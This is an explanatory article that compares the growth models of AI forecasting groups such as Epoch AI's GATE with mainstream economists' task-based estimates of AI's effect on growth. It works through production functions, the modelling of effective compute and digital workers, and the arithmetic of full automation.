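# How AI forecasting groups' growth models differ from mainstream macroeconomics

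## What are the two kinds of model, and how far apart are their answers?

Growth models are small mathematical descriptions of how an economy turns work, machines and knowledge into output, and why output rises over time. In recent years, two sets of researchers have added artificial intelligence (AI) to these models and got very different results. Most academic economists, central banks and official bodies such as the OECD and the IMF estimate that AI will add between 0.1 and a few percentage points to annual growth. The forecasting groups, which are research organisations that mainly work on anticipating AI progress, have built models in which the world economy can grow by 20 or 30 percent a year. World output doubles in about 23 years at the recent average growth rate of about 3 percent, and would double in under three years at 30 percent.

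Both sides draw on one body of theory, and most of that theory fits into a small example.

### The common toolkit

A production function is a rule that gives output for any quantities of inputs. Picture an economy in which 100 workers and 100 machines make 100 units of output a year, under the rule

Output = A × machines^(1/3) × workers^(2/3)

with A equal to 1. Double both inputs and output doubles. Double only the machines and output rises to 126. A further 100 machines bring it to 144, so the first batch added 26 units and the second only 18. Economists call this pattern diminishing returns to capital.

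The rule above has the Cobb-Douglas form. If competing firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output, the exponents equal the inputs' shares of output, so the owners of machines receive a third and workers two thirds, however many machines there are. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) puts capital's share across the developed world at roughly a third for as long as records exist.

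Cobb-Douglas builds in one particular answer to the question of how easily machines can stand in for people. The constant-elasticity (CES) form leaves the answer open:

Output = A × [1/3 × machines^ρ + 2/3 × workers^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. If machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to workers, firms raise the ratio of machines to workers by σ percent. At σ = 1 the formula turns into Cobb-Douglas. With the number of workers fixed at 100, output comes to:

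| Machines | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 120 | 126 | 133 |
| 300 | 129 | 144 | 167 |
| 1,000 | 143 | 215 | 400 |
| Without limit | never above 150 | no ceiling, but ever smaller gains | no ceiling, steady gains |

When σ is below one, the hundred workers cap output however many machines are added. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that put the economy-wide elasticity between labour and capital below one. Many models of AI use the same formula with tasks instead of inputs, so the tasks only people can do correspond to the hundred workers.

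The multiplier A is total factor productivity, or TFP. If it rises from 1 to 1.02, the same people and machines make 102 units instead of 100. Statisticians can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate its growth as the part of output growth that increases in machines and workers don't account for. Suppose machines increase by 3 percent in a year, workers by 1 percent and output by 2.7 percent. The inputs account for about 1.7 percentage points of output growth (a third of 3 plus two thirds of 1), and the remaining 1 point or so is TFP growth.

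An economy builds new machines from the output it saves. Suppose it saves a fifth of its output, each machine takes one unit of output to build, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. With 100 machines and 100 units of output, it adds 20 machines and loses 5. As it adds more, the number wearing out rises in proportion, but output rises more slowly. At 800 machines and 200 units of output, the 40 units saved only replace the 40 machines lost, so growth stops.

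If a machine at the same price can also do one worker's job, the economy can buy more of every input, and diminishing returns disappear. With unchanged saving and wear, growth settles permanently at about 5.6 percent a year, even with no new ideas. If A were 2 instead of 1, the rate would be about 16 percent. Economists call this an AK economy because output is a constant times capital. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) identify the same mechanism as the driver of explosive growth across a range of standard models: society can accumulate AI labour far faster than human labour.

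A fixed saving rate is a convenience. In the Ramsey model (in full Ramsey-Cass-Koopmans, after three economists) a household, or an imagined social planner acting for it, chooses how much to consume and how much to invest at every date so as to maximise

∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt

where c is consumption per person, β measures impatience, g is population growth and η says how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The best plan obeys a short rule: consumption grows at the return on capital minus β, divided by η. With a return of 5 percent, β at 1 percent and η at 2, that is 2 percent a year.

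That leaves the question of why technology improves. Older growth models took a steady rise as given. In the semi-endogenous theory of Charles Jones (1995), researchers produce it, and the level of technology B grows at the rate

θ × B^(φ − 1) × R^λ

where R is the number of researchers and θ a constant. If φ is below one, each percentage gain gets harder as B rises, and steady growth needs a growing research workforce. The long-run rate is λ times the growth of that workforce, divided by 1 − φ. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of −2.1 for φ as coming from the most extensive study of the matter. With λ at one, research employment must then expand by 3.1 percent a year to lift productivity by 1 percent. The "semi" refers to population growth, on which everything here depends and which the theory does not explain.

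Growth theorists designed most of this apparatus to reproduce two regularities that Nicholas Kaldor pointed out in 1957. Over the long run, output per person in industrial countries grows at a roughly constant rate, and labour's share of output stays roughly constant. These Kaldor facts have held up well across countries and decades. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025), points out that constant growth is the exception over a longer span, since world growth clearly accelerated with the Industrial Revolution.

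### Three things that go by the name of mainstream

Growth theory tries to explain why long-run growth has been steady, why some countries are rich, and what would have to change for the pattern to break. Its models can produce explosive growth. In Robin Hanson's 2001 model, output grows at 4.3 percent a year until machines that can do human work become cheaper than people, and at 45 percent afterwards. Trammell and Korinek conclude in a 2026 review in the *Annual Review of Economics* that full automation of production alone would raise growth dramatically and break both Kaldor facts. Neither work gives a date. Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would soon replace all human labour, and the failure of that prediction is one reason most economists who study AI have preferred nearer and smaller effects.

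Task-based models estimate those nearer effects, namely how much AI of roughly the present kind will raise productivity over about a decade. The economist lists the tasks that people do at work, judges which of them AI can help with, and multiplies that share by the cost saving and by the rate at which firms adopt the technology. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises fourteen published forecasts, most of them task-based. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated in 2024 that AI would raise US TFP by no more than 0.71 percent over ten years. Researchers at the European Central Bank (ECB) and the IMF adapted his framework to Europe. The OECD added links between industries, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, did a similar calculation for the United States. The bank Goldman Sachs had already published a much higher figure in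 2023, as had Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, who added a lasting boost to innovation on top of the direct gain.

Budget offices and central banks have to set interest rates or estimate the cost of next year's laws, so their models focus on inflation, unemployment and swings in demand. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is typical. CBO (2026) forecast output, prices, jobs and interest rates through 2028, quarter by quarter for the first year, in enough detail to show a government shutdown pushing some spending from late 2025 into early 2026. CBO (2025) bases its longer-run projections on potential GDP, the output an economy can sustain, and on trends in the labour force and TFP. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average growth of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. CBO (2026) treats AI as one influence among several, expecting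 the spread of generative AI to speed up productivity growth while an ageing population holds back the supply of labour.

Such a baseline is weak evidence of official disbelief in an AI boom, though people sometimes cite it for that. CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law, and even an analyst who gave explosive growth a one in ten chance would leave it out of a middle projection.

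### The forecasting groups

The second literature grew out of attempts to predict when human-level AI would arrive. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, traces this work back to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "bio anchors" report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Cotra estimated how much compute (computing capacity for training and running AI) it would take to train a system able to do human work, and when someone could afford it. Her median estimate was 2050. She also converted improvements in algorithms into an equivalent amount of extra compute. The total, called effective compute, has been the central quantity in this literature ever since.

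Open Philanthropy then turned to growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, assessed the chance that world output would grow by more than 30 percent in some year before 2100. He based his case on very long-run history. World growth has sped up enormously over 10,000 years, although growth per person at the economic frontier has been constant for the last 150. Davidson's explanation is that for most of that time more output led to more people as well as more capital and ideas, and that the link to population broke when richer families began to have fewer children. He argued that AI that can do people's work would restore this link. His 2023 "takeoff" model divides AI research into tasks and follows what happens as AI takes them over.

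In the same year, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) published a review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They used the 30 percent threshold and measured growth from the previous peak of world output, so that a recovery from a crash would not count. They gave three arguments in favour: increasing returns once AI joins the research workforce, the speed at which a digital workforce could expand, and the one-off jump in output if automation came quickly. They also considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warned that the models extrapolate well beyond the experience that supports them.

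Two years later Epoch AI released GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Investment buys effective compute, effective compute determines which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them, and part of the extra output goes back into compute. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), presents the economic part as an otherwise standard Ramsey setting, and a reader of the previous pages will recognise the pieces. Output is Cobb-Douglas in labour tasks, capital and a fixed factor such as land:

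Y = A × T^(1 − α − μ) × K^α × F^μ

In GATE, the labour term T is a CES combination of a continuous range of tasks. Its ρ is below zero (−0.65 by default, an elasticity of about 0.6), so the tasks that humans still do limit the gains from automating the others. For tasks that AI can do, digital workers add to human ones. TFP stays constant, so all of AI's effect comes through a larger workforce, not through general scientific progress.

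Forethought, a smaller research organisation, concentrates on AI that does AI research, which GATE leaves out. Davidson, whose main subject this is, now works there, according to an interview with him in Faster, Please!'s *Acceleration though AI-automated R&D*. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, set out the conditions under which feedback between research and output overcomes the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The two camps overlap, since one of the paper's co-authors is Anton Korinek, an academic economist who also co-wrote the 2023 productivity forecast and both reviews of growth theory.

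### The published estimates

The table expresses the main figures as percentage points added to annual growth. Most come from Cunningham's summaries. One row shows Korinek and Donghyun Suh's simulation of an economy that reaches full automation within 20 years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, the research arm of an AI company, models three scenarios up to 2030. The table includes only the most extreme of these.

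| Estimate | Date | Region | Horizon | Measure | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | April 2024 | US | 10 years | TFP | at most 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton | September 2025 | US | to 2035 | productivity and GDP | 0.15 |
| IMF | April 2025 | Europe | 5 years | productivity | 0.2 |
| ECB | March 2025 | euro area | 10 years | TFP | 0.3 |
| OECD | December 2024 | US | 10 years | TFP | 0.25–0.6 |
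| OECD | June 2025 | US, UK and similar | 10 years | labour productivity | 0.4–1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | US | 10 years from wide adoption | labour productivity | just under 1.5 |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | May 2023 | US | first 10 years | productivity | 2.8 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | September 2026 | US | growth in 2030 | GDP | about 13 |
| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | advanced economies | 20 years to full automation | GDP | about 16 |
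| GATE, default settings | March 2025 | world | growth by 2035 | world output | about 27 |

The published numbers for the last three rows are total growth rates of 15, 18 and 30 percent. The table shows these rates minus a baseline of 2 percentage points for rich countries and 3 for the world.

Even specialists often confuse total gains with yearly rates. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu and Korinek by comparing Acemoglu's ten-year total of 0.71 percent with a yearly rate of 18 percent. The ratio between the yearly rates is over two hundred to one. Korinek and colleagues make the same mistake when they place the Penn Wharton model among forecasts of roughly 1.5 points a year, since 1.5 percent is the total gain by 2035 in the brief that Cunningham summarises.

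The economists also disagree a good deal among themselves. Goldman Sachs's estimate is about twenty times Acemoglu's, a slightly larger ratio than that between GATE's estimate and Goldman Sachs's. Some of the gap comes from comparing TFP with labour productivity, which eventually rises about one and a half times as much as TFP, once firms have invested in response. Different judgements about the inputs matter more. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with inputs based on their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times his answer.

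The jump from Goldman Sachs's estimate to GATE's has a different cause. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the spread in published estimates largely to different expectations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across all cognitive work. According to the paper, AI researchers expect AGI, most economists do not, and the low estimates consider only the capabilities of recent models. A task-based estimate therefore describes today's AI spreading through today's economy, whereas GATE describes a world in which AI can do every task once there is enough compute.

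Korinek and colleagues provide the best test of this explanation because they kept one model and changed only its inputs. The model is task-based and conventional, with an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks and very little extra growth from automated research. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a point to growth by 2030. In the extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by that year, the economy grows by 15 percent. Changing the assumptions about what AI can do, how fast it spreads and how much it saves was enough to move the model's forecast most of the way from the OECD's to Epoch's.

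GATE looks less unusual when compared with the Anthropic Institute's model at similar amounts of automation. The two models come from opposite traditions, but their growth rates are within a factor of two of each other. Potlogea and Ho report that growth in GATE exceeds 20 percent once AI can do 30 percent of all tasks, and 30 percent once it can do somewhere between 50 and 70 percent. With extra frictions included, growth is 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks. The Anthropic Institute's model gives 15 percent growth when AI can do half of cognitive work, which is around 30 percent of the economy if cognitive work makes up about 60 percent, as Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek estimate. The comparison is rough because growth also depends on how quickly automation arrives.

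The difference in questions does not settle how likely such automation is, or when it would happen. The economists surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave a 14 percent chance to exceptionally rapid progress by 2030, and agreed that it could bring major increases in growth. GATE contains no such probability. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), gives growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average during automation, or 6 to 60 percent a year, and advises against treating the results as precise predictions. Ege Erdil, the lead author, has said that he does not expect growth in the United States to average 30 percent over the next ten years. Acemoglu's 0.07 points, by contrast, is his actual estimate for the decade ahead.

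## Why treat compute as a separate input to production?

Most macroeconomic models treat a data centre as capital, like a lorry or a warehouse. GATE has a stock of ordinary capital and a separate stock of computing power, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) instead of dollars. The model treats what this computing power produces as labour. *GATE* devotes about fourteen pages to how money becomes computing power and about five to the economy that uses it.

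### Computers as ordinary capital

The previous section's example had one capital good, machines. With K for the stock, I for investment and δ for the fraction that wears out each year, the rule was:

Change in K = I − δ × K

A common refinement treats computers as equipment whose price falls. A dollar of investment then buys q units of equipment, q rises over time, and the first term becomes q × I. Statisticians estimate q by comparing chips' prices with their performance. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reproduce official US figures in which microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004, 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2008, and 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013.

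The effect of such progress on growth depends on the share of income that goes to computers. If that share is 1 percent in a Cobb-Douglas production function, doubling the number of computers raises output by about 0.7 percent. The share stays at 1 percent no matter how many computers there are, so even a trillionfold increase would raise output by only about a third.

Many recent models of AI avoid this result without treating compute as a separate input. They let capital take over tasks from people, so capital's share can rise. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), for instance, has one general capital good, and compute matters because it lowers the cost of automating a task. This approach is enough to study the effects of automation once it happens, but it helps little in estimating how much automation a given sum of money buys, or when. GATE includes a compute stock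 to answer those questions.

### From dollars to effective compute

GATE's calculation starts with the price of a chip. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI training chip when Epoch AI built the model, costs about $30,000 and performs about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. Its hardware efficiency, H, is therefore roughly 10^18 FLOP a year per dollar.

The stock of hardware, Q, is the number of operations that all the chips in use can perform in a year. It follows the same kind of rule as any other equipment:

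Change in Q = I × H − δ × Q

Here δ is 0.3, a loss of 30 percent a year, compared with 6.5 percent for GATE's ordinary capital. Epoch took the 0.3 figure from the failure rate of the graphics chips in Titan, an American supercomputer.

Chip factories take about two years to build, so the cost of expansion rises steeply with its speed. If x is the amount of new hardware in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the default settings multiply the list price by

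((2x + 1)^4 − 1) / 8x

Increasing the stock of compute by a tenth costs about a third more than the list price, and doubling it costs ten times the list price.

The next step is software. An algorithm that needs half as many operations for the same result is worth as much as a second set of chips. GATE expresses this with a multiplier S, which starts at 1 in 2025, and effective compute is the product:

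C = Q × S

The planet can only get rid of so much heat, which limits Q to twenty billion times the starting stock, so the limit makes no difference for a long time.

Both H and S improve through research. The rule is the semi-endogenous one from the previous section, with research spending R in place of a number of researchers. For either kind of efficiency X,

Growth rate of X = θ × X^(−φ) × R^λ

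(This φ is one minus the φ used earlier, so a higher value means that progress gets harder faster.) A further factor slows growth as X approaches a ceiling. With Epoch's default values the two technologies behave quite differently:

| | Hardware, H | Software, S |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending at the start | $100 billion a year | $5 billion a year |
| λ | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| φ | 0.077 | 0.32 |
| Growth rate at the start | 27.5% a year | 70% a year |
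| Growth rate after a tenfold gain, with the same spending | 18% a year | 25% a year |
| Ceiling, relative to the start | 100,000 times | 10,000 times |

With λ at 0.14, doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only 10 percent. Software improves faster at first but becomes harder to improve sooner.

Putting the pieces together gives the law of motion for effective compute:

Change in C = C × (growth rate of S) − δ × C + I × H × S

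The three terms are the gain from better software on chips already in place, the loss from wear, and the new chips.

GATE's starting values fit together poorly. The model begins with 10^28 effective FLOP a year for running AI systems, which is $10 billion worth of chips at the H100's price, but its default spending on AI hardware is $200 billion a year. Under the adjustment-cost formula, that spending buys chips with a list price of about $13 billion, and the stock still initially grows at nearly 100 percent a year. The mismatch arises partly because GATE cuts estimates of the world's AI computing capacity by a factor of ten or more, on the grounds that much of it would not be available. The appendix also prices the H100 at $40,000 and gives the software ceiling as 10,000 in one place and 100,000 in another. These problems don't undermine the equations, but they are a reason to treat the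 early years of a simulation as approximate.

### Why better software counts for more at first

In the law of motion, software growth multiplies all of C, but hardware efficiency applies only to new investment, because chips already in a data centre do not speed up when a manufacturer releases a better design.

Suppose the owners of a stock of 100 units spend just enough to replace the 30 that wear out each year. If S doubles, they have 200 effective units at once, without buying any chips. If H doubles instead, they still have 100 at first, but their usual budget now buys 60 units a year. The stock climbs to about 126 after one year, 150 after a little over two, and 190 after nearly eight. It levels off at the same 200, but getting there takes years of spending on chips.

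Part of the growth in AI capacity therefore needs no saving. At the starting rates, software adds 70 percent a year and wear removes 30 percent, so effective compute would grow by 40 percent a year even if nobody bought another chip. The only spending would be a few billion dollars on research, in a world economy of $110 trillion. Ordinary capital has no such source of growth. This difference also affects when to invest. Buyers who expect better hardware have a reason to wait, because today's chips will soon look expensive, but expected software gains are no reason to wait because they will also apply to chips bought today.

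Growth theorists have long distinguished progress built into new machines from progress that makes old and new machines alike more productive. GATE applies both to a single stock of compute. In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub called this combination critical and said he knew of no earlier model that had done it.

History supports the emphasis on software. Thompson and his co-authors find that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms for language models were worth a 22,000-fold increase in training compute, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. That is about a tripling each year for algorithms and a gain of about 50 percent a year for hardware. GATE starts with slower rates for both.

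### From effective compute to digital workers

AI systems use compute both to train models and to run them (inference). Training a model takes compute once, and the trained model can then be copied any number of times. Running it takes compute every time. In GATE, each year's effective compute is split between training, where it adds to the size of the largest training run, and running models on tasks. A larger training run widens the range of tasks that AI can do, along a curve that the next section examines. More compute for running models increases the amount of work AI does on tasks already within that range.

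Up to a point, one use can stand in for the other. A chess program plays better if it has longer to search, and a language model often does better if it can try a problem many times and pick the best answer. GATE's rule is

Capability = training compute × ι^(1/m)

where ι is the factor by which the system increases its running compute and m is 2 by default. A system that uses a hundred times the running compute thus performs like one with ten times the training. The exchange has a limit: ι cannot exceed 100,000, so extra running time can make up for a training run that is at most about 300 times too small.

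The last step turns running compute into labour:

Digital workers on a task = running compute on the task / compute needed to match one human worker for a year

Epoch ranks tasks from 0 (easiest to automate) to 1 (hardest) and assumes that the compute they require rises along this scale from 10^15 to 10^24 FLOP a year. The lower figure is based on a 1990s program that used about a million operations to recognise each written character. The upper figure is based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, raised by one or two orders of magnitude because the brain is so efficient.

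These figures complete the calculation for one H100 and for the whole of GATE's starting stock:

| Position of task | FLOP a year per digital worker | Digital workers per $30,000 chip | Chip cost per digital worker | Digital workers if all 10^28 FLOP went to this task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^15 | 30 million | $0.001 | 10 trillion |
| 0.25 | 1.8 × 10^17 | 170,000 | $0.18 | 56 billion |
| 0.5 | 3.2 × 10^19 | 950 | $32 | 320 million |
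| 0.75 | 5.6 × 10^21 | 5 | $5,600 | 1.8 million |
| 1 | 10^24 | 0.03 | $1 million | 10,000 |

The same chip can replace enough clerks to populate a city when the task is reading characters, but only a thirtieth of a person at the hardest job. A thousand digital workers on an easy task may therefore be worth very little, and adding up digital workers across tasks would give a meaningless total.

The costs in the table apply only if the largest training run is big enough for the task. If the task requires ten times more training than that run provides, the running cost rises a hundredfold, and a digital worker at the midpoint costs $3,200 instead of $32. If the task requires more than about 300 times as much, AI cannot do it at any price. Under GATE's default settings, AI can do only the first tenth of tasks in 2025.

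For the hardest task, a digital worker needs about 33 chips. Wear on those chips alone costs $300,000 a year, while the average human worker in GATE's world economy produces about $31,000 a year. A hundredfold improvement in H and S combined would reduce the cost of the chips to $10,000 and the annual wear to $3,000. If H and S kept improving at their starting rates, this would take a little under five years.

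### The same idea in academic economics

Pascual Restrepo of Yale reached almost the same formula from the other direction. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, writes the amount of any kind of work as

Work done = labour + compute / α

where α is the compute it takes to replicate one person's work. GATE's digital workers are the second term. Restrepo defines AGI as the state in which α is finite for every kind of work, and asks what happens as compute grows without limit.

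Restrepo's answer depends on a distinction between bottleneck work, such as producing energy, and supplementary work, possibly including hospitality and the arts. Output can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, but only if bottleneck work expands or becomes ever more valuable. He proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, though it may leave some supplementary work to people because compute is worth more elsewhere.

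A small example shows why this changes growth. Suppose output is the square root of task one times task two. Compute does the first task, at one unit of compute per unit of work. A hundred people do the second, at one unit of work each, and replacing one of them takes four units of compute. While AI cannot do the second task, output is √(100 × compute), so quadrupling compute only doubles output. Once AI can do both, all compute still goes to the first task until there are 400 units, and any compute beyond that is split between the two. From then on, the 100 workers are equivalent to 400 units of compute, and output is (compute + 400) / 4.

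| Compute | Output if AI can do only the first task | Output if AI can do both | Workers' share of output when AI can do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 400 | 500 | 20% |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 10,100 | 1% |

Compute and labor now add together in production instead of multiplying each other. Without other technical progress, output grows at the same rate as compute in the long run. Wages stop rising with output, but they stay above zero because each worker still saves four units of compute. If AI also does science, output grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as compute, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 3.1, which matches the estimate of research difficulty that Trammell and Korinek cite, output grows about 1.3 times as fast as compute.

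The idea that compute deserves its own place in production has support well outside the forecasting groups. Unlike GATE, Restrepo's model takes the growth rate of compute as given, based on past trends, and nobody has to pay for the compute. In the long run, output grows at the same rate as compute, whether that is 3 percent a year or 30 percent, so the model gives no growth forecast of its own.

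Thompson and colleagues, who discussed Restrepo's paper at the conference where he presented it, thought its main gap was that it assumed the supply of compute instead of explaining it. They argued that the path to AGI depends on the economics of that supply, and that future models should explain it. GATE had already done so seven months earlier. Thompson and colleagues thus make a better case for GATE's compute block than GATE's own developers did in much of their writing.

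They also expected the supply of compute to be a problem. Chips are close to atomic limits, algorithms have limits too, and without gains in either, more compute costs proportionally more money. They cited an analysis of computer vision which found that people would remain the cheaper choice for many automatable tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. To show that some abilities might need vastly more compute, they used the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, on which the best AI system then scored 16 percent and the average person 62 percent. Later systems have scored far higher, so that example is dated, but domains may still differ greatly in the compute they need.

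### Does labour accumulate?

Epoch describes the mechanism that drives growth in GATE as "labor accumulation", because investment in AI lets an economy build up labour, which it otherwise could not. Golub liked most of the paper but disagreed with this description. A digital worker is a copy of a model that someone starts when there is work and shuts down afterwards, so it is not stored. In his view, the economy instead builds up ideas, in the form of algorithms and software, and the specialised physical capital that they run on.

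He is right about the economics, and GATE's equations support him. The variables that carry over from one year to the next are the chips Q, the efficiencies H and S, and the size of the largest training run. The model recalculates the number of digital workers each year from the available compute. *GATE* acknowledges in a footnote that the phrase is a metaphor and that the underlying process resembles ordinary capital accumulation.

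Changing the name would affect how readers interpret the results, though not the numbers themselves. Readers who are told that the labour force has grown a thousandfold may assume that it earns wages, when the income goes to the owners of chips and software. Calling both of them labour also obscures how differently chips and algorithms behave. Chips wear out at 30 percent a year and each can do one job at a time, while an algorithm does not wear out and every chip can use it at once. Golub's description keeps these properties separate, and they are why the hardware and software equations differ.

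Both Golub's version and Epoch's leave open whether compute is enough to do physical work. In GATE, a digital worker needs only running compute, whether the task is bookkeeping or plumbing. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a bundle that includes energy and lets computers control machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) questions this treatment. It adds essential physical tasks to Restrepo's model and shows that human labour survives if even one of them is impossible to do with any amount of compute. The same happens if a task requires a very large but finite amount of compute and compute stops growing. In GATE, robots have no separate cost, so this possibility does not arise.

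### What one index leaves out

Effective compute is useful because it reduces the state of AI technology to a single number, the product of physical compute and software efficiency. This works only if a given software advance is equivalent to the same proportional increase in compute on a small system as on a large one.

Evidence from late 2025 suggests that algorithmic progress often depends on the scale of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that some of the most important advances in training language models save more compute at larger scale. Developers at the frontier gained efficiency by factors of tens of thousands, while smaller developers saw progress closer to that of hardware. The measured rate of progress also depends on which older system a researcher takes as the baseline. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic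 progress from test scores, assumes that gains are independent of scale. It leaves scale-dependent gains to later work because the data needed to distinguish the two are scarce.

If software gains depend on scale, the asymmetry between hardware and software weakens, because some software progress would come only to those who keep buying chips. The figure of 40 percent growth in effective compute without any purchases would then be too high, and a shortage of chips or power would slow hardware and software progress at once. GATE could be too optimistic if compute spending stalls, even if it is roughly right when spending booms.

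Epoch acknowledges the scale problem and two others. The first is that some steps in training must happen one after another, so more chips do not speed them up. *GATE* cites research which found that the time needed to move data could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. On the model's default path, full automation requires a capability of 10^36.5 effective FLOP. Extra running time can supply a factor of about 300 and software a factor of at most 10,000, which leaves a training run of at least 10^30 physical operations. That is well inside the range where data movement might limit training, but *GATE* does not model the slowdown.

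The other admitted gap is data. An AI model with ample compute but few examples of a task may never learn it, especially if the examples come from the physical world and are expensive to collect. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) builds an academic growth model around this constraint. Its economy has people and one capital good, and the productivity of capital at each task depends on the data available for that task. Work produces data as a by-product, so workers gradually train their replacements. If the amount of capital is fixed, automation is slow in the long run, and people keep doing some tasks for a very long time. But once the economy can also accumulate capital, growth becomes explosive, even if returns to data diminish steeply. Leaving data out therefore seems more likely to bias GATE's dates than its eventual growth rates.

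*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the compute AI companies use for experiments from what they use to train and run models, and notes that a shortage of any one kind could hold back progress if the others cannot replace it. In GATE, by contrast, research on chips and algorithms takes money but no compute, so experiments never compete with training runs for chips.

### How much detail a growth model needs

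Soon after GATE's release, the economists and podcast hosts Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed it in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Fradkin thought the compute block assumed too many functional forms. He would have preferred to let the economy invest directly in effective compute, with a single number for how much each dollar adds. Benzell agreed that this side was somewhat over-modelled and wanted more thought given to how compute turns into automated tasks. They liked the distinction between training and running models, and the formula for digital workers, which was the most sophisticated version they had seen.

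Benzell also noted that GATE makes little use of that distinction, because a single planner divides compute optimally between training and running models. The split would matter more if companies got it wrong, for example if five laboratories each paid to train much the same model. Benzell would divide the training figures by five to allow for this, though compute is growing so fast that this might mean a delay of only a year. Golub pointed out that large models usually cost more to run per word than small ones, whereas in GATE more training makes a hard task cheaper to run. Both can be true if a larger model solves the task in fewer steps, but he wanted Epoch to explain this.

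But with Fradkin's shortcut of using one number for what a dollar adds, effective compute could not grow without new chips, and slower hardware progress would look the same as slower software progress. The shortcut would also remove quantities that outsiders can check. Chip prices, training runs and hardware spending are all observable, at least roughly, and people noticed the mismatch between GATE's starting stock and starting budget only because the model includes both.

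Treating compute as a separate stock links money spent now to the date at which machines can do a given amount of work. A forecasting group that wants to know when automation will arrive has good reason to model that link, while an economist estimating the effects of today's AI over ten years can reasonably leave it out. The separate stock is not the source of GATE's very high growth rates. Farboodi and her co-authors get explosive growth with one capital good, and the Anthropic Institute's model, which also has just one, reaches 15 percent growth in its extreme scenario.

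Epoch AI's guide to the online version of GATE recommends it for studying the broad dynamics of automation but calls its quantitative predictions much less reliable. In the digital-worker formula, for example, Epoch allows for a hundredfold error in either direction in how much more compute the hardest tasks require than the easiest. The chips for one digital worker on those tasks could therefore cost anywhere from $10,000 to $100 million. At the starting pace of progress in hardware and software, each hundredfold error shifts the date when that worker becomes affordable by nearly five years.

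## What if machines could do every task?

The hardest tasks in GATE are still far too expensive for machines to do. Suppose the cost falls until machines can do everything that people are paid to do. Growth theorists have a fairly definite answer to what would follow, and the forecasting groups borrowed it. The disagreement is over whether a forecast should include this scenario.

### Workers that an economy can build

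Growth in the first section's small economy stopped at 800 machines, when each machine had only an eighth of a worker to run it.

Now let a robot do one worker's job, at the price of p machines. Owners get the most output by putting a third of their capital M into machines and two thirds into robots. Once the robots far outnumber the original workers,

Output = A × (M/3)^(1/3) × (2M/3p)^(2/3) = q × M, where q = 0.53 × A / p^(2/3)

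and the capital stock grows at

Growth rate = s × q − δ

where s is the saving rate and δ is wear. M has dropped out of the growth rate, so an economy with a thousand times as much capital grows just as fast. This is the AK economy of the first section, where a robot cost the same as a machine.

The price of the robot matters a great deal. With A at 1, a saving rate of a fifth and wear of 5 percent a year:

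| Price of a robot, in machines | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|
| 10 | none |
| 3 | about 0.1% |
| 1 | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 11.8% |
| 0.25 | 21.7% |
| 0.1 | 44% |

If robots can do every task but each one costs as much as ten machines, growth still stops, when capital reaches about 840 units instead of 800. Full automation keeps growth going only if the robots are also cheap enough.

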